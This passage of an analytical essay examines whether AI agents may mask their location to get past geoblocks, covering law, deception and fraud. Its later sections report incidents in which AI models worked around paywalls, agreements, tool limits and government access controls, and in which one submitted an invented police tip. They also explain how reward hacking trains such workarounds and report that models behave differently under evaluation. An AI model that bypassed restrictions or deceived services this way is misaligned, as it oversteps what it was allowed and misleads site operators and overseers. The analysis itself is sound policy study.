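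Other states have considered going further. The digital-rights group EFF describes a Wisconsin bill that would have made such sites block everyone using a VPN, and a Michigan bill that would have made internet providers block VPNs. Wisconsin's legislators removed the VPN clause in early 2026. EFF objects that a website can't tell whether a VPN user is in Wisconsin, so a site facing such a rule must either stop serving the state or refuse VPN users everywhere. People could still get around the block by renting a cheap server and routing their traffic through it.

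Utah's definition raises the same difficulty for agents, even when nobody is hiding anything. If a user in Salt Lake City sends a cloud agent to a covered site from a server in another state, the law still treats her as being in Utah, but the site's operator cannot tell that from the connection. To be safe, the operator would have to check every visitor's age or block hosting companies' addresses, and blocking those addresses would shut out most cloud agents wherever their users live.

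## Does it matter whether a business or a law set the block?

A developer could adopt a simple rule that lets an agent mask its location at its user's request to get past a commercial restriction, but never to get past a legal one. The agent could open the German newspaper for the reader in Chicago, because the newspaper blocks foreign readers only for lack of advertising. It couldn't place a bet for the woman in London on a prediction market closed to Britain. The rule covers only the agent's apparent location, so it wouldn't allow a false address or declaration on either site.

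### The case for the rule

The ban on bypassing legal restrictions fits the argument in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) that AI agents should be loyal to the people they act for, but only within the law. That argument is about high-stakes settings, such as government, and requirements such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. A betting site's location check is a much smaller matter, so the argument supports the ban only by extension. It doesn't support the permission to bypass blocks set by a business, since a lawful act can still break a promise or cost somebody money.

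A better reason for the rule is that business and legal restrictions usually protect different people. If a user gets past a regional price, the seller loses some revenue and the user may lose her account. Legal restrictions on gambling and trading also protect minors, people who have excluded themselves from betting, and traders on the other side of a deal.

Legal restrictions also expose the service to penalties. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, fined the pornography site Fapello £600,000 for going about four months without effective age checks, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement* (2026). Fapello has since blocked British visitors. The fine was for the missing checks, not for visitors evading a block, but it gives an idea of what a site could owe if a regulator found its block inadequate. A trade body for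 age-check companies, whose members would gain from stricter rules, thinks a geoblock alone may not satisfy Ofcom.

A user can accept the risk of losing her own account, provided the agent tells her about it, but she can't agree to a fine that a website would have to pay. Mistakes with commercial restrictions are also easier to undo. If a company cancels her cheap subscription, she can usually buy another at the local price, whereas reversing a payment to a sanctioned company doesn't undo the breach.

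These are good reasons to treat a typical price block differently from a typical sanctions block. But they are about harm, liability, consent and reversibility, and who set a block is only a rough guide to those.

### Business decisions with the law behind them

Licensing blocks are an awkward case because a contract requires them and copyright law backs the contract. The rule would let an agent use a French IP address to open a film for a user in Berlin, even though the company with the German rights would lose a viewer and the user might break an anti-circumvention law. After the Anne Frank judgment, a publisher may also need such a block to avoid infringing copyright itself.

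The blocks that followed the GDPR are another borderline case. In 2018 roughly a third of the 100 largest American newspapers shut out European readers, according to a NiemanLab count reported by Fortune (2018). In *A Bestiary of Blocking*, Afroz, Javed and colleagues (2018) compared how 7,081 websites responded to visitors in London, Sofia and Frankfurt before and after the GDPR took effect. They found 74 that had worked in all three cities and no longer did. Of these, 47 showed a page citing the GDPR or legal reasons, and all 47 were local news sites.

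These are commercial restrictions, so the rule would let an agent use an American exit address to open one of the newspapers for the woman in Berlin. That seems fairly harmless. The newspaper might track her as it tracks its American readers, which could bring its handling of her data under the GDPR, the outcome it was trying to avoid. But a regulator is unlikely to pursue a small American newspaper over one reader who disguised her location.

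The same reasoning gives a much worse result in Britain. Wells's *Pornhub will block new UK users from next week* reports that Ofcom told pornography sites they "have a choice" between checking ages and blocking the country, and that Pornhub chose to block new British users from February 2026. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* reports that another seven sites have blocked Britain, five dedicated to graphic violence and two to suicide. The law doesn't require these sites to block anyone if they take adequate safety measures, so the blocks count as commercial restrictions. If a 14-year-old in Leeds asked an agent to open one of the suicide sites through a foreign exit address, the rule would allow it. Other safety rules would probably stop the agent, but a sound rule on masking location shouldn't depend on them.

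Some blocks exist only for security. The University of Michigan School of Information notes that a company may find it easier to block a whole country than to fix the systems that hackers there are attacking. An honest user in that country does no harm by getting in, but her agent would be evading a security measure, and the site couldn't easily tell the agent from an attacker.

A commercial block can itself be unlawful, as when a Polish shop refuses a French customer in breach of the Geo-blocking Regulation. A rule that lets agents bypass commercial blocks helps this customer, but it treats them the same as someone who only wants a lower price that the seller may lawfully reserve for local residents.

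### Laws that censor

Suppose a government orders a foreign news site to hide its reports from people in the government's own country, and the site geoblocks them. An agent that obeyed legal restrictions would respect this block, which would help the government keep the news from its citizens.

Supporters of law-following agents prefer law to morality as a limit on what agents do. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that democratically enacted laws have more legitimacy than moral principles, come from recognised sources and are usually more precise, and that courts can settle disputes about them. The legitimacy argument is weak when voters cannot remove the government that ordered the block. The other advantages may remain, but even a precise censorship order can be a bad reason to refuse a reader. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues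 also conclude that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly, since people object to perfect enforcement even of laws they support.

It is also unclear which country's law the agent should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists this as an open issue for AI systems in general. In the case of the student in Tehran, her government blocks a news site that American law allows a company to help her reach.

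Government blocks can also affect many sites that no one meant to ban. Russia used to block websites by IP address, and many unrelated sites can share one address. By June 2017 it had blocked about 6.5 million online resources, 97% of them without legal justification, according to a Slovak non-profit's figures in Cloudflare's *Die unbeabsichtigten Folgen der Sperrung von IP-Adressen*. These blocks were in the network rather than on the websites' servers, but a user could get past either kind by connecting through another country.

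A developer could exempt censorship from the rule, but would then need a way to recognise it. Democracies order blocks too: in the second half of 2025, Cloudflare geoblocked 1,238 domains in France and 457 in Britain over copyright, according to its *Transparency Report*. The company says it may comply with such orders if they are proportionate, follow due process and are transparent. These criteria mostly concern how a government made its order, so a developer that adopted them could avoid judging every banned article, but would still have to decide which countries' courts to trust.

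### What an agent can learn from a refusal

To follow the rule, an agent has to know which kind of restriction it has met. One signal is the 451 status code, which Bray (2016), in *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles*, defines for cases where a server's operator has received a legal demand to deny access. The page should explain who made the demand, under what law, and which people and material it covers. With that information, an agent could apply the rule fairly easily. But Bray warns that software can't rely on the code, because some authorities may want to keep their demands secret.

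Few websites use it. The censorship-monitoring study *ICLab* (2019) found only 23 sites that sent a 451, although it had measuring points in many countries. The best evidence comes from Cuba, which is under an American trade embargo. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, tested popular websites over a home connection there in May 2023 and found 546 that geoblocked it:

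| What the Cuban visitor received | Websites |
|---|---|
| 403 (forbidden) | 347 |
| 200 (the code for a successful request), with a refusal page | 32 |
| 451 (unavailable for legal reasons) | 9 |
| Another code, or no page at all | About 160 |

An agent that treated every block without a 451 as commercial would have considered itself free to bypass 537 of these 546 blocks. The researchers couldn't confirm the reason for each one, but many were probably due to the embargo. The dating site match.com let the connection time out. Its terms mention the embargo, but a visitor in Cuba can't open them. An agent could easily mistake such a timeout for a network fault and retry from another country.

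People make similar mistakes. One of ten Cuban internet users who answered the team's questionnaire listed the news site cibercuba.com as geoblocked, but the measurements showed that the connection was cut inside Cuba, which points to Cuban censorship rather than a block imposed from abroad.

A site can also send a 451 when nobody has demanded a block. Of the 47 news sites that shut out Europeans, seven sent a 451 and the other 40 sent a 403. The GDELT Project, which collects news worldwide by machine, was still receiving 451s from American news sites two and a half years after the GDPR took effect. It also received some that seemed to target addresses in Google's data centres, since its staff found that the same pages opened normally on a home connection. An agent in a cloud browser could therefore receive a 451 that has nothing to do with its user's country.

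In Britain, Cloudflare shows a 451 error on pirate sites because of court orders that film studios obtained years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *New Cloudflare Pirate Site Blocking May Already Involve Thousands of Domains*. TechRadar's *Cloudflare cracks down on UK piracy* notes that Cloudflare doesn't appear to have been a party to the case. A company that follows an order addressed to others has arguably made a business decision, even though a court decided that the sites should be blocked.

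Researchers also have trouble telling why websites block a region. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* documents some of the reasons websites give but concludes that their motives remain uncertain. Ablove and colleagues found that 88% of the websites that blocked Cuba gave no informative reason. If other blocks are similar, a cautious agent that treated every unexplained block as legally required would hardly ever use the permission that the rule gives it.

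### Three other tests

A developer could instead ask whether the user is entitled to the content or service in her actual location. The agent could mask its location only if the law there and the service's lawful terms would let her have access without hiding where she is. Pattison and colleagues' proposal on access through agents starts from a similar idea.

Another test is whether anyone other than the user, who has accepted the risk, could lose something they have a right to keep. If so, the agent couldn't mask its location. A shop's profit from an unlawful block wouldn't count, because the shop has no right to it.

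The agent could also consider whether the service would object if it knew where the user was. This takes account of people the agent deals with but doesn't work for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought too little about such third parties, who are central to the law on human agents. But a service's consent doesn't make a transaction lawful. Binance's managers were happy to have American customers, even though serving them was illegal. A shop may also object to foreign customers whom it can't lawfully refuse.

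The table shows what an agent would do under each test if its user asked it to mask its location:

| Kind of block | Commercial or legal | Entitlement | Loss | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price reserved for another country | Mask | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Film licensed only for another country | Mask | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gambling or sanctions | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Usually refuse |
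| Site that left a country to avoid a legal duty | Mask | Refuse | Depends on the duty | Usually refuse |
| Shop that unlawfully refuses a foreign customer | Mask | Mask | Mask | Refuse |
| News site that a government censors | Refuse | Refuse, if local law decides | Usually mask | Usually mask |

The loss test gives the most sensible answers in theory. It distinguishes the American newspaper from the suicide site, and it usually allows a reader to get around censorship. But an agent would have to predict who might lose money or face a fine, and it would be under pressure to guess in its user's favour. Losing $12 from one subscriber in Chicago wouldn't matter to YouTube, but an agent could reason the same way about each of a million others.

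Entitlement is probably the better test for everyday use. It depends mainly on where the user is, what the law there allows and what the service offers there. An agent can look these up or ask about them more easily than it can work out why a website refused it. The test also supports location restoring, since the woman in Berlin is entitled to the German version of a travel site.

The test has drawbacks. The user has to reveal her real location to the agent's operator, and the agent may misread the law or the terms. She also loses access to some harmless content, such as an article in a small American newspaper that blocks European readers.

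People who live under censorship lose the most, because local law may deny them what they need. A developer could make an exception for news and communication when a government's order fails criteria like Cloudflare's. The user would still have to agree first, since she is the one the authorities can punish. Nine of the ten Cubans who answered the questionnaire already used tools to get around blocks on foreign services, and one of them mentioned fear of being found out.

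## Whether masking an agent's location deceives the service

A customer can be entitled to a service and still deceive the company that provides it. If a Polish shop unlawfully refuses to sell to a French customer, she still has a right to buy there. But if her agent switches to a Polish exit address, the shop will probably take her for a customer in Poland. Many people think deceiving someone needs a justification even when it leaves nobody worse off, so it matters whether masking a location counts as deception.

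### Lying and deceiving

Lying is narrower than deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul thinks a lie needs no intention to deceive. In her account, people lie if they say something they believe to be false in a setting where they believe they are vouching for its truth. Both definitions require a statement, which means using signs with an agreed meaning, such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question.

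To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without saying anything, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief (Immanuel Kant's example) or by wearing a police uniform without being an officer. A true statement can also deceive. *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (Saul, 2021) gives the example of mentioning an appearance on a United Nations statistics panel so that listeners will assume the speaker is an expert.

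Unlike lying, deception requires that someone come to believe something false. Some philosophers add that the deceiver must produce the evidence that belief is based on.

### Whether an IP address asserts anything

Routing traffic through another country is not a lie, because a visitor doesn't state its location by sending a source address. People make a statement by using an expression in one of its standard ways, and the standard use of a source address is to give the server somewhere to send its reply. A VPN's exit address does this correctly, since the relay passes the reply on to the agent. The service infers the country from a database that the visitor may never have heard of, and the visitor can't leave the address out.

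An IP address is evidence of where a visitor is, and people can use evidence to mislead. Someone who browses through an Indian IP address and also sets the browser's clock to Indian time adds a second piece of misleading evidence. Sending false coordinates when a page requests the device's position comes closer to a false statement, because the coordinates answer a direct request and have an agreed meaning.

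### From an accidental address to a false answer

When a woman in Berlin uses a cloud agent that runs in Virginia, a travel site may show her its American version. The site has identified the wrong country, but nobody has deceived it, because neither she nor the agent's operator chose Virginia to cause that mistake. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for accidents like this one.

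Her case is different if she learns of the mistake and exploits it. Suppose the agent reports that the site has taken her for an American and is offering a lower price, and she tells the agent to say nothing and book. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count intentionally letting someone keep a false belief as deception by omission. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* likewise includes deliberately withholding information when this misleads the other person. Others would call it deception only if she had done something to cause the belief. In practice, her Berlin address and German card would probably correct the mistake at checkout.

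A VPN used for privacy is harder to classify. Suppose a man in Munich has his agent research an illness through a VPN to keep the website from connecting the search with his home, and the software picks a server in Amsterdam. Keeping people ignorant differs from giving them a false belief. But a location lookup on his connection returns the Netherlands, so his attempt to hide where he lives also creates a mistake about which country he is in.

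He could have foreseen that mistake, but he gains nothing from it. His plan would still work if the website learned his true country and nothing else, so he isn't trying to deceive anyone about it. But if he knows that the site depends on location, choosing a foreign exit is somewhat careless, since a German one would protect him equally well.

The user in Chicago who wants YouTube's Indian price fails the same check, because she wouldn't get that price if YouTube learned where she was. She has her agent use an Indian exit address as evidence that will lead YouTube to conclude, wrongly, that she is in India. This is deception even on the stricter definition, provided it works. If YouTube recognises the VPN and turns the agent away, she has only attempted to deceive it.

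Deception of this kind can be harmless. A retailer might use a VPN or proxy server in India to check that an advertising network is showing its adverts there. It wants the network to treat it as an Indian visitor, much as a mystery shopper wants to pass for an ordinary customer. If the retailer views its own website through the same server, it deceives nobody, because it knows who is visiting.

The last step is to answer a question falsely. A reader in Amsterdam does this if she clicks the green box on the Anne Frank manuscripts site to declare that she is in a country where the works are free. Clicking a labelled box has an agreed meaning, so her click is a false statement. The site also warns about false declarations, which makes it hard to argue that visitors weren't vouching for their answers. If she knows where she is and clicks the box to get in, she has lied by either definition.

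If the reader tells her agent to click the box, she lies through the agent. If she only asked for a passage and the agent clicked the box unprompted, the declaration is still false, but she hasn't lied, because she didn't know about it. Whether the model itself can lie depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, which philosophers dispute. A developer doesn't need to settle that dispute to write honesty rules that forbid the click.

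### Whether the false answer is worse

Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that misleading someone is, other things being equal, no better than lying to them, though many people feel that lying is worse. She concludes that, except in very special contexts, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. As Webber (2023) summarises her reasons, lying and misleading need not differ in intention, in outcome, or even much in the means used.

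Saul's argument is about statements, but it extends naturally to network routes. One reader in Amsterdam might get the manuscripts just by choosing a Belgian exit, while another chooses the same exit and also clicks the green box. Both want the publishers to treat them as being in a country where the works are free, and both get the same text. If Saul is right, the first reader didn't behave better merely because she said nothing false.

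The best reply is that a lie abuses trust in a way that other deception doesn't. Chisholm and Feehan call lying a breach of faith because the liar gets the victim to rely on the liar's word. When software looks up an IP address, nobody is relying on the visitor's word, but a visitor who makes a declaration is asking the service to rely on it. Webber also allows that special considerations, such as an oath to tell the truth, may affect how lying compares with other deception. A declaration with a legal warning is a little like an oath.

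The false click is probably somewhat worse, because after it the visitor can't claim she didn't know her location mattered. But the moral difference between the man in Munich and the user in Chicago is larger, because only the Chicago user needs the company to be wrong about her country.

### The dispute over a chosen exit

People who deny that choosing a VPN's exit country deceives anyone can argue that an IP address only shows where traffic is routed from, that every service knows VPNs exist, and that nobody owes a stranger their location.

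Masking a location isn't lying, because it involves no statement, but an agent can deceive without stating anything. Knowing that some visitors use VPNs changes little for a service unless it can tell which ones. Suppose 10,000 visitors reach a shop from Indian addresses and 100 of them are elsewhere. A shop that knows this can still be 99% confident that any one of these visitors is in India, so it has good reason to rely on the address. If the shop recognises an address as a VPN server's, and half the people using such servers are elsewhere, its confidence falls to 50%.

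The third point is right that a visitor may withhold her location, and the service may then refuse to serve her. But choosing a VPN or proxy exit in India does more than withhold her location, because it gives the service a false one.

The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held an older version of the third point. He argued that a falsehood is a lie only if it violates the listener's right to judge freely, a right that some listeners have given up or lost. By analogy, a shop that unlawfully turns away foreigners might have no right to know where its customers are. Critics find such definitions too narrow, since it seems possible to lie justifiably to a would-be murderer. Their approach works better for masking. The French customer deceives the Polish shop, but the shop's unlawful refusal may justify the deception.

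Masking an agent's location is arguably deceptive because the service relies on the apparent location, and the user chose the VPN or proxy server's location for that reason. This argument is convincing for the Indian subscription. It fails when a service doesn't rely on the IP address, which is true of some services that knowingly accept VPN traffic.

Suppose a news site recognises VPN servers and admits the people using them. If the site treats their location as unknown, using a server in another country doesn't give its operator a false belief. If it serves each visitor the edition for the server's country, choosing a server is like choosing a country from a menu. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they will pay, and each knows the other does it. Neither is vouching for the figure, so in Carson's view neither lies. Visitors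 to this news site are in a similar position, and it would be wrong to accuse them of deceiving its operator.

But a service may accept VPNs for only one purpose. A shop might let VPN users browse because many of them want privacy, yet reserve its low prices for residents. Such a shop accepts the man in Munich but not a customer who uses the same VPN to claim a local price. The publishers of the Anne Frank manuscripts let visitors with Belgian addresses through the first check and then asked them where they were, so they evidently didn't treat the address as conclusive. If a Dutch reader deceived them, it was mainly by answering that question falsely.

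### When only software receives the signal

In most of these examples, a program compares the visitor's address with a database and returns a page without any employee looking at it. The program has no beliefs, so it can't be made to believe something false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition of lying rules out lying to a robot, though some philosophers disagree. It does allow lying to people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A company that sets up a location check has decided in advance how to treat visitors from each country. Someone who gives the check a misleading address gets the company to act on a mistake, even if no employee ever forms a belief about that visitor. Calling this deception stretches the definition slightly, but otherwise nobody could deceive a company that had automated its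 dealings with visitors.

English law treats fraud the same way. Under *Fraud Act 2006, Section 2* (2006), an untrue or misleading representation counts as false only if whoever makes it realises that it will mislead, or at least that it could. *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) explains that people can make a representation to a machine, such as a card reader that checks a PIN, without any human involvement. The notes describe it as artificial to treat software differently from a postal system that receives a false statement nobody reads.

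A representation can also be implied by conduct. Someone who pays with a card implies that they have authority to use it, and the offence doesn't depend on whether the merchant believes them. A prosecutor could argue that connecting through a server in India to get an Indian price implies that the customer is in India. Entering a false country would be a much clearer false representation. The offence also requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, so the man in Munich shouldn't be guilty of it.

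American courts have been more reluctant to find fraud in people's dealings with automated systems. Avraham Eisenberg inflated the price of a token and borrowed more than $100 million against it from Mango Markets, a crypto platform run by code. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, which requires a material misrepresentation, but in May 2025 the judge acquitted him of that charge. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge found that the platform had no rules about borrowing and no ban on manipulation, and rejected the argument that Eisenberg had implicitly vouched for his collateral.

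Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports their argument that the platform's code was no different in substance from the programs banks use to approve loans, and that people controlled and could pause it. Prosecutors also pointed to a user guide that set conditions for borrowers.

A second judge followed the Eisenberg decision in November 2026, as Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains. Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had placed "lure" transactions to attract trading bots and exploited a software flaw to see transactions that were supposed to be private. They then substituted other transactions and obtained about $25 million. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted them. She held that the lures contained no promise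 to the bots' owners, and that violating the "spirit" of a system is not in itself fraud.

Someone who masks their location could use part of this reasoning. In Eisenberg's case, the judge noted that the platform measured the collateral's value for itself. A website likewise reads the exit address for itself, and the connection really does come from that address. The comparison is strongest for a site that has an unexplained filter and no stated rule about location, and weak for YouTube, whose terms forbid false claims of residence.

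Both judges looked for a false representation and found none, and neither acquittal depended on the absence of a human recipient. Fraud is also narrower than everyday deception, and most people would probably agree that the brothers tricked the bots' owners.

### Access equal to the user's

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that an agent acting for a person should have the same presumption of access as that person, "no more, no less". If anyone may read a page anonymously, an agent may too. If the user pays for a subscription, her agent can use it through a token she issues and can revoke. If the law forbids her from copying a million pages for resale, it also forbids her agent from doing so. The principle doesn't cover training AI models on a site's content or serving one site's content to millions of users, because no individual reader does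 anything comparable.

The proposal mainly addresses websites that block all agents and the income lost when agents read pages in place of people. For location, it has much the same consequences as Pattison and colleagues' proposal. "No less" supports restoring the Berlin user's location, and "no more" counts against getting the Indian price for the user in Chicago.

The user in Chicago could object that she can turn on a VPN herself, so an agent that does it for her gets nothing extra. The answer depends on whether "access" means what a person can get or what she is allowed to have. The example of copying pages for resale points to the second meaning, since many people can do that and the proposal still rules it out. On that reading, the Munich man's agent may use a VPN for privacy wherever he may do so himself.

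Bandara and colleagues also want agents to send five new lines of information with each request: the agent's identity, whether its user is anonymous or a subscriber, the purpose of the visit, the user's token and how much content the agent expects to read. None gives a location, so a shop that received all five from the Berlin user's agent would still look up the location of the exit address and get Virginia.

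A sixth line could give the user's country. This would solve her problem without a proxy and reveal no more than an ordinary home connection does. It would also change the ethics of masking, because the line would be a statement, and anyone who knowingly put a false country in it would be lying.

The cryptographic signature that the proposal recommends for the agent's identity wouldn't prevent this, since it would confirm only who operates the agent. Bandara and colleagues accept that operators could also give a false purpose, and compare the problem with email, where authentication reduced some kinds of abuse without ending spam. They suggest watching how agents behave over time. That might expose an agent that claims to read for one person but copies a whole archive. It would reveal little about location, since subscribers in Chicago and Mumbai may use a service similarly.

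### Disclosing the agent or withholding the location

An operator might try to avoid deceiving a service by disclosing that it is using an agent, for instance by signing the agent's requests under Web Bot Auth. This helps with accidental errors, because a travel site that knows it is dealing with a cloud agent has reason to doubt that a Virginia IP address shows where the customer is, and it can ask.

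The signature does much less to prevent deception when the exit location is chosen deliberately. If a signed agent arrives from a residential IP address in Mumbai, the site's operator learns that the visitor is a program but may still conclude that its user is in India. Disclosing that the visitor is a program could even make the operator less suspicious about the location. The disclosure would then resemble Saul's remark about the statistics panel, a true statement that encourages a false belief.

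An agent can honestly decline to give a location if it does nothing else to suggest a false one. Bandara and colleagues defend a similar privacy for identity: "Anonymous is acceptable; unaccountable is not." An agent can leave an optional country field blank, or reply that its user prefers not to answer. But the connection always carries an IP address, so if the operator has chosen a VPN or proxy server in India to create a false impression, leaving the field blank doesn't correct it.

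The agent could instead tell the service that its exit address doesn't show where its user is. The service would then have no reason to rely on the address, and the user's real location would stay private. The man in Munich could send this notice and still keep his search private, although some sites might turn his agent away. If the user in Chicago sent it, YouTube would have a reason to ask where she lives before offering her the Indian price.

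## What agents do when refused, and what developers tell them to do

An agent usually encounters a regional block in the middle of a task, often with nobody watching. It can stop and tell the user or look for another way to get access. No published study appears to have shown agents a regional block and counted how many masked their location, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how agents respond to other refusals, such as fees, agreements and error codes.

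### Claude on restricted websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, both in tests and in the company's own use of the model. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, reached data that a website restricted by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

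The cases involving fees are the closest to a regional block. In a test, the model Claude Mythos 5 got property data from a local government's map without paying for it. It did the same with a state agency's database while working for a researcher at the company. The data was public, and the model used an access token that each site's own pages give to every visitor, so it didn't need anyone's password. A foreign exit address is similar to such a token, because anyone can get one and many sites treat it as enough to let a visitor in.

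On 25 October, Anthropic reported another case, in which Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorisation to get the state of Georgia's aggregate voter counts. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), the company added that Claude had not entered the voter registration system or changed any records.

Mythos 5 also encountered a website that required visitors to accept an agreement on how they would use its data. The model had an application on the same site accept the agreement and then took the data, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). An agent that handles agreements this way would probably also click the green box on the Anne Frank manuscripts site, since it must get past both to reach the content. The green box is more dangerous because an agent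 that clicks it from Amsterdam makes a false statement about where the reader is.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide, describing a sighting it had invented, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. An agent that fills in forms with plausible content could similarly give a shop a false country or postcode without intending to mislead it.

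These cases don't show how common the behaviour is. ITmedia reports that Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, so each incident may come from a very small share of runs. But Search Engine Journal notes that many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. A task that needs a different location is also impossible from where the agent is, so an agent may persist in the same way.

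### How training can reward a workaround

Anthropic attributes part of the problem to training and is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, in which an attempt scores well without doing what the developer wanted.

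Suppose a search task gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 otherwise. A run that stops at a paywall and says so scores 0, while one that gets the data without paying scores 1. Raising the score for an honest report to 0.5 may not be enough. If the grader catches 30% of workarounds and gives them 0, a workaround that would otherwise succeed still averages 0.7. Stopping and reporting scores higher on average only if the grader catches more than half of them. A model that could change its apparent country during such training would have the same incentive to do so whenever a site refused it access.

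Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring catch behaviour like this. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and added tools that detect and block such actions during most evaluations and during internal use of its most advanced models as agents. In testing, the tools blocked every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would catch a new kind of workaround. The October report announced no change to web access in the products Anthropic sells to customers.

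### OpenAI's models on Australian government sites

In its statement *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. One of the sites publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system.

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model reached non-public Medicare statistics while searching for answers. OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That was 84 days after the access. OpenAI says the model did not access personal health records or other sensitive data.

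Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. As with Claude, a model looking for information continued despite a restriction. The Australian case is more serious than Claude's avoidance of fees because the government had not made these statistics available to outsiders, even for a fee.

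OpenAI did not notice until August that a model had opened a government's restricted files, so an ordinary business is unlikely to notice quickly that one of its agents changed its apparent country to finish a purchase. OpenAI has since introduced real-time monitoring that raises an alarm if a model in training interacts with the internet without authorisation, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. Kwon said the company would support a law requiring developers to disclose such incidents.

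### How search tools respond to a website's signals

The incidents show only what agents can do. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI search tools ordinarily behave. The researchers, at the Saudi university KAUST, built two websites and asked the tools questions answerable only by reading particular pages. Each page contained an unguessable code, and each web address carried a tag for the service under test, so the researchers could match every answer to the request that fetched the page. They normally ran each test at least three times, between 15 September and 10 November 2026.

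| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the tool identifies itself | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | As Safari or Chrome on a Mac |
| Reads robots.txt | No | Yes | No sign of it |
| Typical number of requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a 403 or 404 error | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Networks the requests come from | One or two | One or two | More than 1,000 |

The tools from OpenAI and Anthropic did not try again after a website answered their first request with a 403. This result is the most relevant because most of the websites that blocked Cuba in the study by Ablove and colleagues sent that code. It is reassuring about search tools, but they only fetch whatever page the model names. An agent that controls a browser and can switch on a VPN has more ways to respond.

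xAI's tool sends several overlapping requests for each question even when the page loads normally, so the extra requests are not attempts to get past a refusal. But they come from thousands of addresses, and only 38 of 100 checked by hand belonged to hosting companies, so a site that refuses datacentre addresses would let most of the requests through. If the addresses are in several countries, one request might also pass a regional block that stopped the others, without anyone choosing a country for that purpose. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

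The robots.txt file on both test sites allowed every visitor, so the researchers measured which tools read it, not whether they obey a ban. A tool that never reads the file can't follow it, and OpenAI says the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. Anthropic makes no such exception. The researchers also had their sites return errors with a request to wait ten seconds before retrying. None of the tools waited and then retried. Anthropic's gave up, while OpenAI's retried too early after one kind of error and gave up after the other.

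Stored copies create a different problem for regional blocks. All three companies' tools used a page they had fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question, even when the first question came from Saudi Arabia and the second from the United States. Suppose a newspaper blocks American visitors but allows German ones. If a search tool fetches an article through a server in Germany, a reader in Chicago could then get the text from the stored copy without anyone masking a location or sending the newspaper a second request.

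After the researchers repaired a page that had returned a 403, Anthropic's tool kept reporting the failure until the test ended, up to about 11 hours later. An agent that met a regional block through such a tool might still report the site as blocked after the agent's operator had corrected its exit address.

### Whether tests predict ordinary use

Most of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened in tests or training, so they may not reflect what agents do for customers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six OpenAI models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, during long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved less safely in the tests.

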